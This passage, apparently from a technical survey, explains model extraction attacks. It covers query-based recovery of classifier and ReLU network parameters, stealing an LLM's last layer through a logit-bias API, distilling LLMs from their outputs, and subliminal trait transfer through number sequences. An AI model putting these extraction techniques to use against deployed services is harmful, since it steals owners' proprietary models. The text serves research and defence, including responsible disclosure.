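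The last assumption to check is the query budget. Most of the experiments used between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, while attacks without real images usually needed millions, or more than 100 for every picture in the target's training set. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey in which practitioners most often said that outsiders could not query their models at all. Unlimited access was the second most common answer, but some practitioners allowed fewer than 1,000 queries, or fewer than 100. An attack that needs 20 million queries is no threat to a model with limits like these, but 250 well-used answers might be enough for an attacker who already has the right pictures.

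## Calculating a model's parameters from its answers

In the clothing experiment, even a learner who had all the target's training data could not train a substitute past 93.4% fidelity. A learner who knows the target's general form can sometimes do much better by calculating the target's parameters. The learner knows the formula and the input, so each answer gives an equation in which only the parameters are unknown. With enough equations, the learner can solve for them.

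### Logistic regression

The easiest target is logistic regression, one of the most popular classifiers. It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds a bias *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}.$$

The learned parcel sorter was a model of this kind with a single feature. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x + b.$$

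The learner can compute the left side from the answer, and the right side is a plain sum of the unknowns. Suppose a model has two features and the learner sends three queries.

| Query | Probability returned | ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.498 | *b* = 0.498 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.498 | *w*₁ + *b* = 2.498 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.498 | *w*₂ + *b* = −0.498 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives weights of 2.000 and −0.996. The true weights are 2 and −1, and the true bias is 0.5. The small errors come only from the service rounding its answers to three decimals.

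A model with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 queries are enough, provided that none of the equations follows from the others. The learner can choose all the queries in advance, and their number does not depend on the amount of training data. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on models trained on several public datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the targets' by less than one part in a billion. At Google's minimum price, an attack would have cost less than ten cents. Anyone who planned to send the model more than *d* + 1 queries would save money by extracting it first.

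With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear, and no formula gives an exact solution. Tramèr and colleagues solved them numerically, by adjusting a candidate's parameters until its probabilities matched the recorded answers. This is the training loop of the previous section, except that the learner knows the exact form of the target. For multiclass logistic regression, the search has a single best solution, so it can't get stuck on a wrong one. They copied a model with 530 parameters using 530 queries, and the copy chose the same class as the target on every input tested. A small neural network with 2,225 parameters was harder to copy, because the search can settle on a solution that is only locally the best. After 11,125 queries, the copy agreed with the network on 99.96% of test inputs.

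Decision trees need a different method. In a tree, an input goes through a series of tests, such as whether a person's income exceeds some threshold, until it reaches a "leaf" that holds a label and a confidence value. Since different leaves often have different confidence values, Tramèr and colleagues used the value to recognise which leaf an input had reached. They then varied one feature at a time to find where the value changed, much as the learner at the depot found the cut-off. Copying two trees hosted by BigML took 1,150 and 4,013 queries, and the copies matched the originals on every input tested.

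### Finding a neuron by its kink

Many neural networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, passes the total on if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. In symbols, it computes max(0, *z*). The smallest useful example has one input and one neuron:

$$f(x) = 3\cdot\max(0,\,2x-4)+1.$$

The neuron is off below *x* = 2, and the output stays at 1. Above 2 the neuron is on, and the output rises by 6 for each unit of *x*. The graph is therefore two straight lines that meet in a kink.

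A learner who queries 0, 1, 3 and 4 gets the answers 1, 1, 7 and 13. The line through the first two points is *y* = 1 and the line through the last two is *y* = 6*x* − 11. They cross at *x* = 2. A fifth query there returns 1, which matches both lines. If the graph had a second kink between 1 and 3, the fifth answer would almost certainly have been different.

The learner now knows that a neuron switches on at *x* = 2 and that the slope changes by 6 there. The 6 is the product of the neuron's incoming weight, 2, and its outgoing weight, 3. As with the doubled and halved parameters in the first section, no query can reveal the two weights separately, but 6·max(0, *x* − 2) + 1 gives the same output as the original for every *x*. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) lists other changes that no query can detect,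 such as reordering the neurons in a layer or merging two identical ones.

Only a positive factor can be moved between the two weights. The function 3·max(0, 4 − 2*x*) + 1 also has a kink at 2 where the slope rises by 6, but its neuron is on to the left of the kink. In this small example, the neuron is off on the side where the output is flat. In a larger network, other neurons usually make the output slope on both sides, so the kink alone is not enough to determine which side the neuron is on. Finding this missing plus or minus sign for each neuron later became a major obstacle.

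With several inputs and one layer of neurons, the network computes

$$f(x)=\sum_k a_k\max(0,\,w_k\cdot x+b_k)+c.$$

Once the learner has found an input at which neuron *k* is about to switch, it nudges input *i* up and down and finds that the slope in that direction changes by *a*ₖ|*w*ₖᵢ|. Doing the same with input *j* gives *a*ₖ|*w*ₖⱼ|, and dividing one by the other removes *a*ₖ and leaves the ratio of the two weights' magnitudes. To learn whether the weights have the same sign, the learner nudges both inputs together. The two effects add up if the signs match and partly cancel if they differ. The learner can then calculate the bias, because *w*ₖ · *x* + *b*ₖ is zero at the kink.

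Jagielski and colleagues turned this into a working attack on networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of neurons between input and output. They moved along a random straight line through the space of inputs, on which every neuron switches exactly once, and located the kinks by intersecting lines as above. To determine a neuron's overall sign, they found an input at which all the neurons received zero, and a direction that affected only that neuron. A step in this direction changes the output only if it switches the neuron on. Once they knew the first layer, they could calculate the second with ordinary linear algebra.

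Copies of handwritten-digit classifiers with up to 50,000 parameters gave the same answer as their targets on all 10,000 test images. With 100,000 parameters, the answers differed on two images. The attacks took between about 150,000 and 1.2 million queries. Roughly once in 10,000 measurements, a slope estimate was wrong, which made one weight wrong and, in turn, that neuron's bias.

A copy with such high fidelity can still have large errors elsewhere. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) applied the same attack to a network with 100,480 parameters and measured the output instead of the chosen digit. In the worst case, the copy's output differed from the original's by about 34.

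All these methods depend on choosing the inputs. Working from a fixed collection of input-output pairs can be hard. Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite Blum and Rivest, who showed in 1993 that even deciding whether a three-neuron network can fit such a collection is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

### Peeling off one layer at a time

Carlini and colleagues argued that extracting a model is a problem in cryptanalysis, the study of breaking ciphers. A cipher uses a secret key to turn a message into encrypted text, and a neural network uses secret parameters to turn an input into an output. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that keep their keys secret from an attacker who can choose the messages. Designers of neural networks aim for accuracy and have never tried to meet this standard, so it would be surprising if their networks met it.

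The attack recovers the first layer, uses it to calculate what the second layer receives, recovers that, and continues to the output. Depth causes several problems:

- A kink may come from any layer. The learner treats every kink as if it belonged to the first layer and calculates the weights. Two kinks of the same first-layer neuron give the same weights, while kinks from deeper layers give results that match nothing else, so the learner keeps only the repeated ones.
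- The learner cannot set the inputs of a deeper neuron directly. At any one point, about half the neurons feeding it are off, which hides their weights. The learner therefore finds several kinks of the same neuron and combines the partial results.
- Errors grow from layer to layer. An error of one in a million in the first layer can become one in ten thousand in the second and prevent recovery of the third. A refinement step doubles the number of correct digits in the layers recovered so far.
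- The method for finding signs in a single layer works only if the learner has enough control over the neurons' inputs. Otherwise, the learner has to try every combination of signs in the layer.

The table gives the results for three of the networks they attacked. The last column is the largest possible difference between the target's output and the copy's when every input lies between 0 and 1.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Parameters | Queries | Largest error |
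|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 40, 20 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

The first attack took less than an hour. For practical purposes, these copies are functionally equivalent to their targets, which no attack in the previous section achieved. But the conditions favoured the learner, which knew the number of layers and neurons, could send any numbers as input, and saw the target's complete output, calculated with 64-bit precision.

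A layer of 20 neurons has about a million possible combinations of signs, and a layer of 256 has 2^256, or about 10^77. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found ways to avoid searching through them all. In the most widely applicable one, the "neuron wiggle", the learner starts at a kink and makes a small change to the input that affects the chosen neuron strongly and all others weakly, then makes the opposite change. The change that turns the neuron on passes through it, and so usually alters the output more. Other neurons can obscure this effect, so the learner repeats the test at 200 different kinks of the same neuron and infers the sign from the overall result.

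They tested their methods on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.25 million parameters, trained to classify CIFAR-10 pictures. Finding all 2,048 signs would take about half an hour on a computer with 256 cores. However, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that these experiments assumed the learner already knew the size of every weight and lacked only the signs. *Beyond Slow Signs* had found that recovering the sizes was the bottleneck, and that in practice the existing method failed after the third layer.

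Liu and colleagues traced the failure to two causes. Deep in a network, small changes to the input can no longer move all the neurons independently, so the learner collects too few independent equations. In the CIFAR-10 network just described, the changes could move the 256 neurons of the later layers in only about 68 independent directions. Also, kinks from deeper layers can produce matching results, so the learner can mistake them for kinks from the layer under attack. After correcting for both problems, Liu and colleagues carried out what they describe as the first complete extraction in polynomial time using only queries.

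The main targets were much smaller than the 2023 network. Each had eight hidden layers of eight neurons and took CIFAR-10 pictures as input, which gives about 25,000 parameters, nearly all in the first layer. The attack recovered almost all the weights, and the copy's output was within 0.04% of the target's on 73% of the input space. This is a large advance in the depth of network that can be copied, but the copy is much less exact than those of 2020, and the error figure doesn't cover the other 27% of the input space.

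### When the target returns only a label

With hard-label access, the learner sees only where the target changes its answer. For a logistic regression, this reveals the border between the two classes but not how quickly the probability changes across it. For example, the weights (2, −1) with bias 0.5 and the weights (4, −2) with bias 1 give the same label for every input.

In a ReLU network, the border has kinks. Suppose a network receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, and answers "above" if *y* is greater than the example function *f*(*x*), and "below" otherwise. For any *x*, the learner can find the border by repeatedly halving a range of *y* values, as at the depot. Repeating this for several values of *x* traces out the graph of *f*, with its kink at *x* = 2. This gives the learner the same information as before but takes many queries for each point instead of one.

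*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack that in theory achieves functional equivalence under these conditions. The attack took several hours on a single processor core for a network of 100,000 parameters. The number of queries grows polynomially with the size of the network, but the computing time grows exponentially. Later that year, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) reported an attack whose queries and computing time both grow polynomially. This attack extracted nearly a million parameters from a CIFAR-10 network with 832 neurons in four hidden layers. Liu and colleagues note that the fourth layer of this network strongly compresses its input, so the difficulties they found in deep networks did not arise.

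Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute the claim that the attack always runs in polynomial time. A neuron that is on for almost every input has hardly any kinks for the learner to find. Canales-Martínez and colleagues, whose learner saw the full output, had considered such neurons harmless because a neuron that is always on acts as a linear step that the next layer can absorb. They also never encountered one in their trained networks. Ito and colleagues reply that in the hard-label setting a single such neuron can stop the attack, and that ignoring it causes a noticeable error. Observing it switch becomes exponentially harder with depth, so the attack is not always polynomial. They propose recovering the missing parameters from their effect on deeper layers.

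*Normal Alignment* (2026) describes a more accurate way to recover the signs from labels alone, using the angles of the flat pieces that make up the border. The experiments used pictures of only 8 by 8 pixels, so the networks had 64 or 192 inputs instead of the 784 or 3,072 that full-sized MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures require.

### Which networks remain out of reach

Researchers have also begun to drop some of the other assumptions. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, extracted networks whose neurons still have a kink but let a scaled-down signal through when their input is negative. Their attack worked even when the target returned only its highest probabilities. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) covers convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. *Breaking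 TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) cites attacks on graph networks and on models with softmax attention, a central component of language models.

These methods do not yet extend to large models in everyday use. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), the main line of polynomial-time attacks typically requires targets that calculate with 64-bit numbers, and works only on relatively small or simple networks, mostly ones whose layers do not get wider. The attacks do not work on the paper's own targets, which are larger convolutional networks that use 16-bit numbers. Precision matters because the learner measures slopes by comparing the outputs for two nearly identical inputs. A 16-bit number holds only about three significant digits, so rounding can erase the difference between those outputs.

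Smooth neurons, such as those that use the sigmoid, pose another problem because they have no kinks. The mathematician Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that a sigmoid network's outputs still determine its architecture and weights, apart from trivial changes such as reordering neurons. But his theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the outputs, and a learner has only a finite number of imprecise answers.

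Language models combine most of these obstacles. Their input is text, so an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount to measure a slope. They use smooth neurons and other components that the ReLU attacks were not designed for. They are also far larger. Meta's LLaMA 65B has 65 billion parameters, about 50,000 times as many as the largest network in this line of work.

### The last layer of a language model

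Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, therefore began at the other end of the network. A language model processes a prompt through many layers and summarises the result as a list of *h* numbers, the hidden vector. Its last step multiplies this vector *g* by a fixed matrix *W* to get one logit for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary:

$$z = W g.$$

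The vocabulary size *l* is much larger than the length of the hidden vector, *h*. In the LLaMA models, *l* is 32,000 and *h* is between 4,096 and 8,192. The 32,000 logits cannot vary independently, because the model computes them all from only *h* numbers.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden size of two. The learner sends three prompts, whose hidden vectors are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 3).

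| Token | Row of *W* | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | (−1, 3) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The learner sees only the last three columns. Each contains five numbers, but the third column is the sum of the first two. More prompts would add nothing new either, because every hidden vector of length two is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the logits combine in the same way. If the hidden size had been three, the third prompt would normally have produced a column that no combination of the first two could match. The learner can therefore find the hidden size by counting the independent columns.

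The columns also reveal most of *W*. The columns for prompts 1 and 2 form a five-by-two table equal to *W* multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix made up of the two hidden vectors. No query can identify this matrix, because the earlier layers could compensate for multiplying *W* by any such matrix without changing any output. In real language models, the earlier layers can compensate for only some of these changes, but for enough of them to make exact recovery of *W* impossible. For LLaMA 7B, *W* contains 131 million numbers and the unknown matrix contains 16.8 million.

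Real models round their calculations, so no column is an exact combination of others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to measure how much the collected columns vary in each independent direction. Once the number of directions reaches the true hidden size, the variation in any further direction drops sharply to the level of rounding error. For five of six open models, this method gave the correct size or missed it by one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768. When the researchers inspected that model, they found that it uses only 757 directions at its normal precision.

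### Getting the logits from a commercial service

No commercial service known to Carlini and colleagues returned all its logits. OpenAI's returned the logarithms of the probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a "logit bias" to chosen tokens to make them more or less likely, which is useful for keeping a model's answers to a fixed format. The learner can add a large bias *B* to four tokens at a time, which pushes them into the top five alongside the token *R* that was the most likely to begin with. If *y* stands for the logarithms returned, then for each of the four tokens

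$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B.$$

The unknown total in the softmax formula is the same for both tokens, so it cancels. The learner therefore gets four logits relative to *R* from each query, and repeats the query with new tokens until it has covered enough of them. Finding the hidden size, *h*, takes slightly more than *h* tokens.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models, as available in January 2024.

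| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the layer itself for ada and babbage, but did not attempt this on the other three models, to keep the weights secure. To check the two layers, they chose the unknown matrix that gave the best match with OpenAI's real weights. The typical remaining error was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in their tests on open models. They then deleted the data.

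The researchers also used the logits to infer a detail of the models' design. Language models rescale their hidden vector before the last step. One common method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which removes one independent direction. When the researchers subtracted the average of all the collected logit vectors, the number of independent directions for ada and babbage fell by one, as expected for models that use LayerNorm.

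None of this produces a working copy, because the last layer can't answer a prompt without the others. In LLaMA 7B, it holds about 2% of the model's parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layer before it, because the steps in between are not linear. The hidden size is still commercially sensitive because it roughly indicates a model's total size, which companies often keep secret.

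The researchers informed the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper describes these changes only as similar to those it recommends. The simplest recommendation is to remove the logit bias or replace it with a list of forbidden tokens. A milder one is to prevent customers from using a logit bias and seeing probabilities in the same query, which makes the attack about ten times more expensive but does not prevent it. A learner who sees only the chosen token can still raise another token's bias until that token is chosen instead, then use the bias required to calculate the difference between their logits. The best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when the service also returned probabilities.

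## Imitating a large language model from the text it produces

To copy a whole language model, not just its last layer, a learner can collect text the target has produced and train another language model to imitate it. As in the attacks on BERT-based classifiers, the copy usually starts from a public pre-trained model, such as Meta's LLaMA.

### Turning text into training data

The choice of queries depends on how much of the target the learner wants to copy. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes targeted extraction, which uses prompts that exercise a particular skill, from general extraction, which needs a broad and varied set of prompts.

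Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tried to copy both the general behaviour of OpenAI's ChatGPT and a single skill, answering short factual questions. For the general copy they used passive observation, without sending any queries. They gathered about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a public research collection and 10,000 exchanges from two chat servers. To copy the single skill, they showed ChatGPT five sample questions with answers and asked for similar ones, repeating this until they had 6,000.

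The learner then filters the answers, removing duplicates, malformed text and, where a program can check them, wrong solutions. Next comes fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on new examples. For a prompt *x* and an answer made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*_L, the copy's loss is

$$-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L}\ln q(y_n \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{n-1}),$$

where *q* is the probability the copy gives to the token that the target actually wrote. This is the cross-entropy loss of an earlier section with each token as a hard label, so one answer of 500 tokens supplies 500 labels. Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush named the method sequence-level distillation in 2016.

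A learner can estimate the target's probabilities from sampled text, but it needs many samples. Suppose that at some point in an answer the target writes "large" 70% of the time and "big" 30% of the time. A single answer shows only one of the two words. Over many answers to the same prompt, the copy's average loss is lowest when it also splits its choice 70 to 30. The learner would need roughly 100 samples to estimate the 30% to within about five percentage points, but most contexts appear in the data only once. If the service returned probabilities, the learner would get both numbers in one response.

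Fine-tuning shows the copy only the target's own answers. In a further stage, the copy can write two answers to each prompt and the target can choose the better one. These choices can train a reward model, which gives each answer a score *R*. For a preferred answer *a*⁺ and a rejected answer *a*⁻, its loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\big(R(a^+)-R(a^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the answer the target chose scores 2 and the other scores 1, the reward model gives the target's choice a probability of 73%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the copy to write answers that score higher. For mathematics and programming, the reward can instead come from checking the result, which requires no further output from the target.

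### How one wrong word leads to others

During fine-tuning, the copy predicts each token from text that the target wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. If it writes something the target never would have, it has to predict the next token from a context that its training data didn't cover, which makes another error more likely.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem for imitation learning in 2010. A human driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of the driver contain few examples of steering back from the edge. A network trained on them may drive well in the middle of the lane but fail once it drifts. If the learner errs on a fraction *ε* of the steps along the expert's path, its total error over *T* steps can grow in proportion to *εT*² instead of *εT*. Doubling the length of the task can therefore quadruple the total error, as long as errors are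 rare.

For a language model, suppose the copy chooses the target's token 99% of the time, independently at each step. The chance that 500 tokens in a row all match is

$$0.99^{500}\approx 0.0066,$$

or about 0.7%. If the copy recovers immediately from each mismatch, it gets five tokens wrong on average. If the first mismatch spoils everything after it, the average is about 402.

Many mismatches between the copy's text and the target's are harmless. An answer with "big" instead of "large" may be just as good, and a target that samples its words will rarely repeat its own text exactly either. A wrong number early in a calculation is more serious because every later step may depend on it.

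### Training the copy on its own writing

The remedy is to train the copy on its own output, using what the target would have done at each point. For language models this is called on-policy distillation, because the text comes from the copy's current behaviour, or "policy". In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), the copy receives the first 64 tokens of a document and writes a continuation. The target computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in the copy's text, and training moves the copy's probabilities towards them. If the copy's third word is a mistake, the copy still learns how the target would continue from there.

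Tang and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the reverse direction. With *p* for the target and *q* for the copy, the loss at each position is

$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

The direction of the loss affects which errors increase it most. Suppose the target gives three words probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%. A copy that gives each word a third has a loss of 0.36 in the usual direction and 0.91 in reverse, because it often writes a word that the target almost never would. A copy that always writes the first word has an infinite loss in the usual direction, because it never writes the second, but a loss of only 0.69 in reverse. The reverse loss can therefore stay low for a copy with less variety than the target, if everything the copy writes is plausible for the target.

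A version that needs less computation, published by the American company Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, uses only the probabilities that the two models give to the token the copy wrote. Both versions need the target to score text the copy wrote. The target's owner can get these scores, and so can anyone who has downloaded the target if it is an open model. A learner who receives only text has to ask the target to correct or compare the copy's answers, which reveals less per query.

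### Copies of ChatGPT that sounded right

Gudibande and colleagues tested how much of a language model's ability another model can gain by training only on its text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA models (7 and 13 billion) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

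On all three kinds of standard test, however, the general copies did no better than the models they started from, and adding more ChatGPT text did not help. The tests measured general knowledge with exam questions, programming with short coding tasks, and factual recall with Natural Questions, a set of questions answerable from Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions answered correctly. ChatGPT scored 31%.

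| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

The narrow data closed 36% of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and 64% for the larger one. Some of this gain may come from learning the answer format. The test requires an exact match, so a model that has learned to chat can lose points for a correct answer in the wrong form, while a model trained on the 6,000 short answers learns the right form. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect that conversational training conflicts with such tests. But format is less likely to explain the lack of progress on the exam questions, which are multiple choice.

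The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without imitation training also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained copy did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One copy explained the difference between two machine-learning algorithms in the same layout as ChatGPT, with an opening paragraph, a list and a summary, but got the difference wrong. Crowd workers without expertise could easily miss such errors.

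Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pre-training, its first and longest stage of training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to use that ability. Their imitation data was roughly a thousand times smaller than a pre-training set. Starting from a larger model improved the copies much more than collecting more answers. However, they tried only simple ways of choosing data and did not use reinforcement learning.

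### What reasoning traces added

The answers people collected from ChatGPT in 2023 rarely contained long step-by-step working. Newer models write a reasoning trace before the final answer, in which they try approaches, check results and correct mistakes. A copy trained on these traces learns from the intermediate steps as well as the result. The traces also include recoveries from errors, which should help with the problem Ross and Bagnell described.

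The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much this could help. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company first trained a large model by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers and use of a set format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Further training made the reasoning more readable and produced R1. DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller open models on R1's traces. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), these models did better than small models trained directly with the same reinforcement learning.

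Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked in *s1* how few traces would be enough. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly mathematical, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answer them. They then discarded badly formatted examples and every question that either of two of Alibaba's Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. They had earlier picked 384 examples for quality, and they brought the set to 1,000 by drawing from the remaining questions across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. Fine-tuning a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on this set took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

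Their comparison includes other models of the same size. MATH500 consists of competition mathematics, and GPQA Diamond of science questions at doctoral level.

| Model | Reasoning traces used | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 from QwQ | 43.3% | 82.4% | 56.8% |
| s1 | 1,000 from Gemini | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
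| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 from R1 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| R1-distilled | 800,000 from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

The targets scored 50.0% (QwQ), 60.0% (Gemini) and 79.8% (R1) on AIME, so the copies closed much of the gap between the ordinary Qwen model and their targets. The R1-distilled model also beat OpenAI's o1-mini on all three tests. These scores are from early 2025, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The extra 799,000 traces may not explain the whole gap between s1 and the R1-distilled model, because the models also differ in other ways.

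### New ability or a better use of old ability

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pre-training had already exposed the Qwen model to a great deal of reasoning, and that the 1,000 traces only activated what it had learned. Several of their results fit this explanation. Only 53.6% of the traces reached the correct answer, yet training on them nearly doubled the model's AIME score. Training on all 59,000 traces raised the score to 53.3%, which is one more problem solved than with the selected 1,000. The choice of traces still mattered, since training on 1,000 chosen at random gave only 36.7%.

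The researchers also made s1 reason for longer without any extra training. When the model was about to stop, they blocked the marker that ends its reasoning and added the word "Wait", which often led it to recheck its work. In one example, it corrected its count of the *r*'s in "raspberry" from two to three. With this control over the length of its reasoning, s1 scored 56.7% on AIME, up from 50.0% when it stopped by itself.

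They also let the original Qwen model answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, but it still scored below s1. This doesn't refute their explanation, because voting succeeds only when the model gives the correct answer more often than any other. Checking whether any of the 64 attempts was correct would be a more direct test of what the model could already do. Random guessing would rarely pass this test, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 64 guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time.

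Even that would leave open whether the traces had taught the model a method it could previously find only by luck. To test this, researchers could fine-tune one copy of the model on the target's traces and another on the original model's own successful attempts at the same problems. If the second copy improved as much as the first, the target would have contributed little beyond the choice of problems.

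Facts are easier to classify, because no style of reasoning can recover a date that the model was never trained on. This is why the ChatGPT copies gained so little from general conversations. The R1-distilled model also gained less on GPQA than on AIME, which fits this pattern because science questions depend more on knowledge. Where traces mostly elicit existing ability, the quality of the starting model limits the copy, and better open models make imitation possible with fewer queries. Some companies therefore hide their models' traces, a defence discussed in a later section.

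### Copying a single skill

A learner who wants to copy only one skill can use a much smaller model. *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier attacks that fine-tuned models small enough to run cheaply to repeat ChatGPT's answers, which transferred its performance on a particular task, or its coding ability, to them.

LoRD, a method by Zi Liang and colleagues, is meant for targets already trained with reinforcement learning to follow human preferences. The copy generates its own answers instead of reproducing the target's word for word. LoRD uses the target's answer to help sort the copy's answers into preferred and rejected ones, then uses reinforcement learning to widen the gap between their probabilities. Because the copy trains on its own answers, the method resembles on-policy distillation, but it needs only text from the target. Sun and colleagues say that LoRD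 uses queries more efficiently than ordinary fine-tuning and that its copies are less likely to pick up watermarks, which are hidden patterns that owners put in their models' text.

JudgeStealer copies a target model's ability to judge other models' answers, which is valuable because a judge can supply the rewards for training another model. A judge may score one answer, choose between two, or rank several. Sun and colleagues found that these forms usually agree, with comparisons derived from a target's scores matching its direct comparisons 88.7% of the time. JudgeStealer therefore collects only scores. If four answers to a question receive 8, 6, 5 and 3 out of 10, those four queries also provide six comparisons and a complete ranking.

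JudgeStealer chooses questions unlike those it has already sent, and answers that the copy scores with low confidence. It also chooses queries on which the copy shows bias, such as scoring an answer higher when it has a meaningless introduction, or changing its choice when two answers swap places. If the target gives a score of 7, training also gives the copy partial credit for nearby scores such as 6 and 8, because they are smaller errors than a 2.

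The targets included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the main copies had only 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The copies' best agreement with their targets was 73.3% for scores, 87.0% for comparisons and 71.6% for rankings. In a weaker but more typical result, one copy came within a point of GPT-5.4's score 59% of the time, compared with 49% for the best earlier method. Uniform random guessing would achieve about 28% if the target used all ten scores equally often. The 87.0% for comparisons is about as high as one could expect from this approach, because the target's own scores and comparisons agree only slightly more often than that.

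### Traits that pass through unrelated text

The text a target writes can also change a copy in ways that have nothing to do with its content. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design, which they repeated:

1. An instruction tells the target that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
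2. The target receives a few three-digit numbers and continues the sequence. It does this for thousands of sequences.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
4. The copy, which starts as the same model without the instruction about cats, is fine-tuned on the remaining sequences.
5. The researchers ask the copy questions such as what its favourite animal is.

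The copy names cats more often after training, although its training data contained only numbers. Cloud and colleagues found this effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments with the same Qwen model, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a target's preferences can also transfer to its copies through random tokens, chemical symbols, mathematical reasoning and computer code. The copies often acquired these preferences imprecisely. When a target preferred one city, animal or colour, its copy's preferences for related ones also rose, and some rose more than the preference for the target's favourite.

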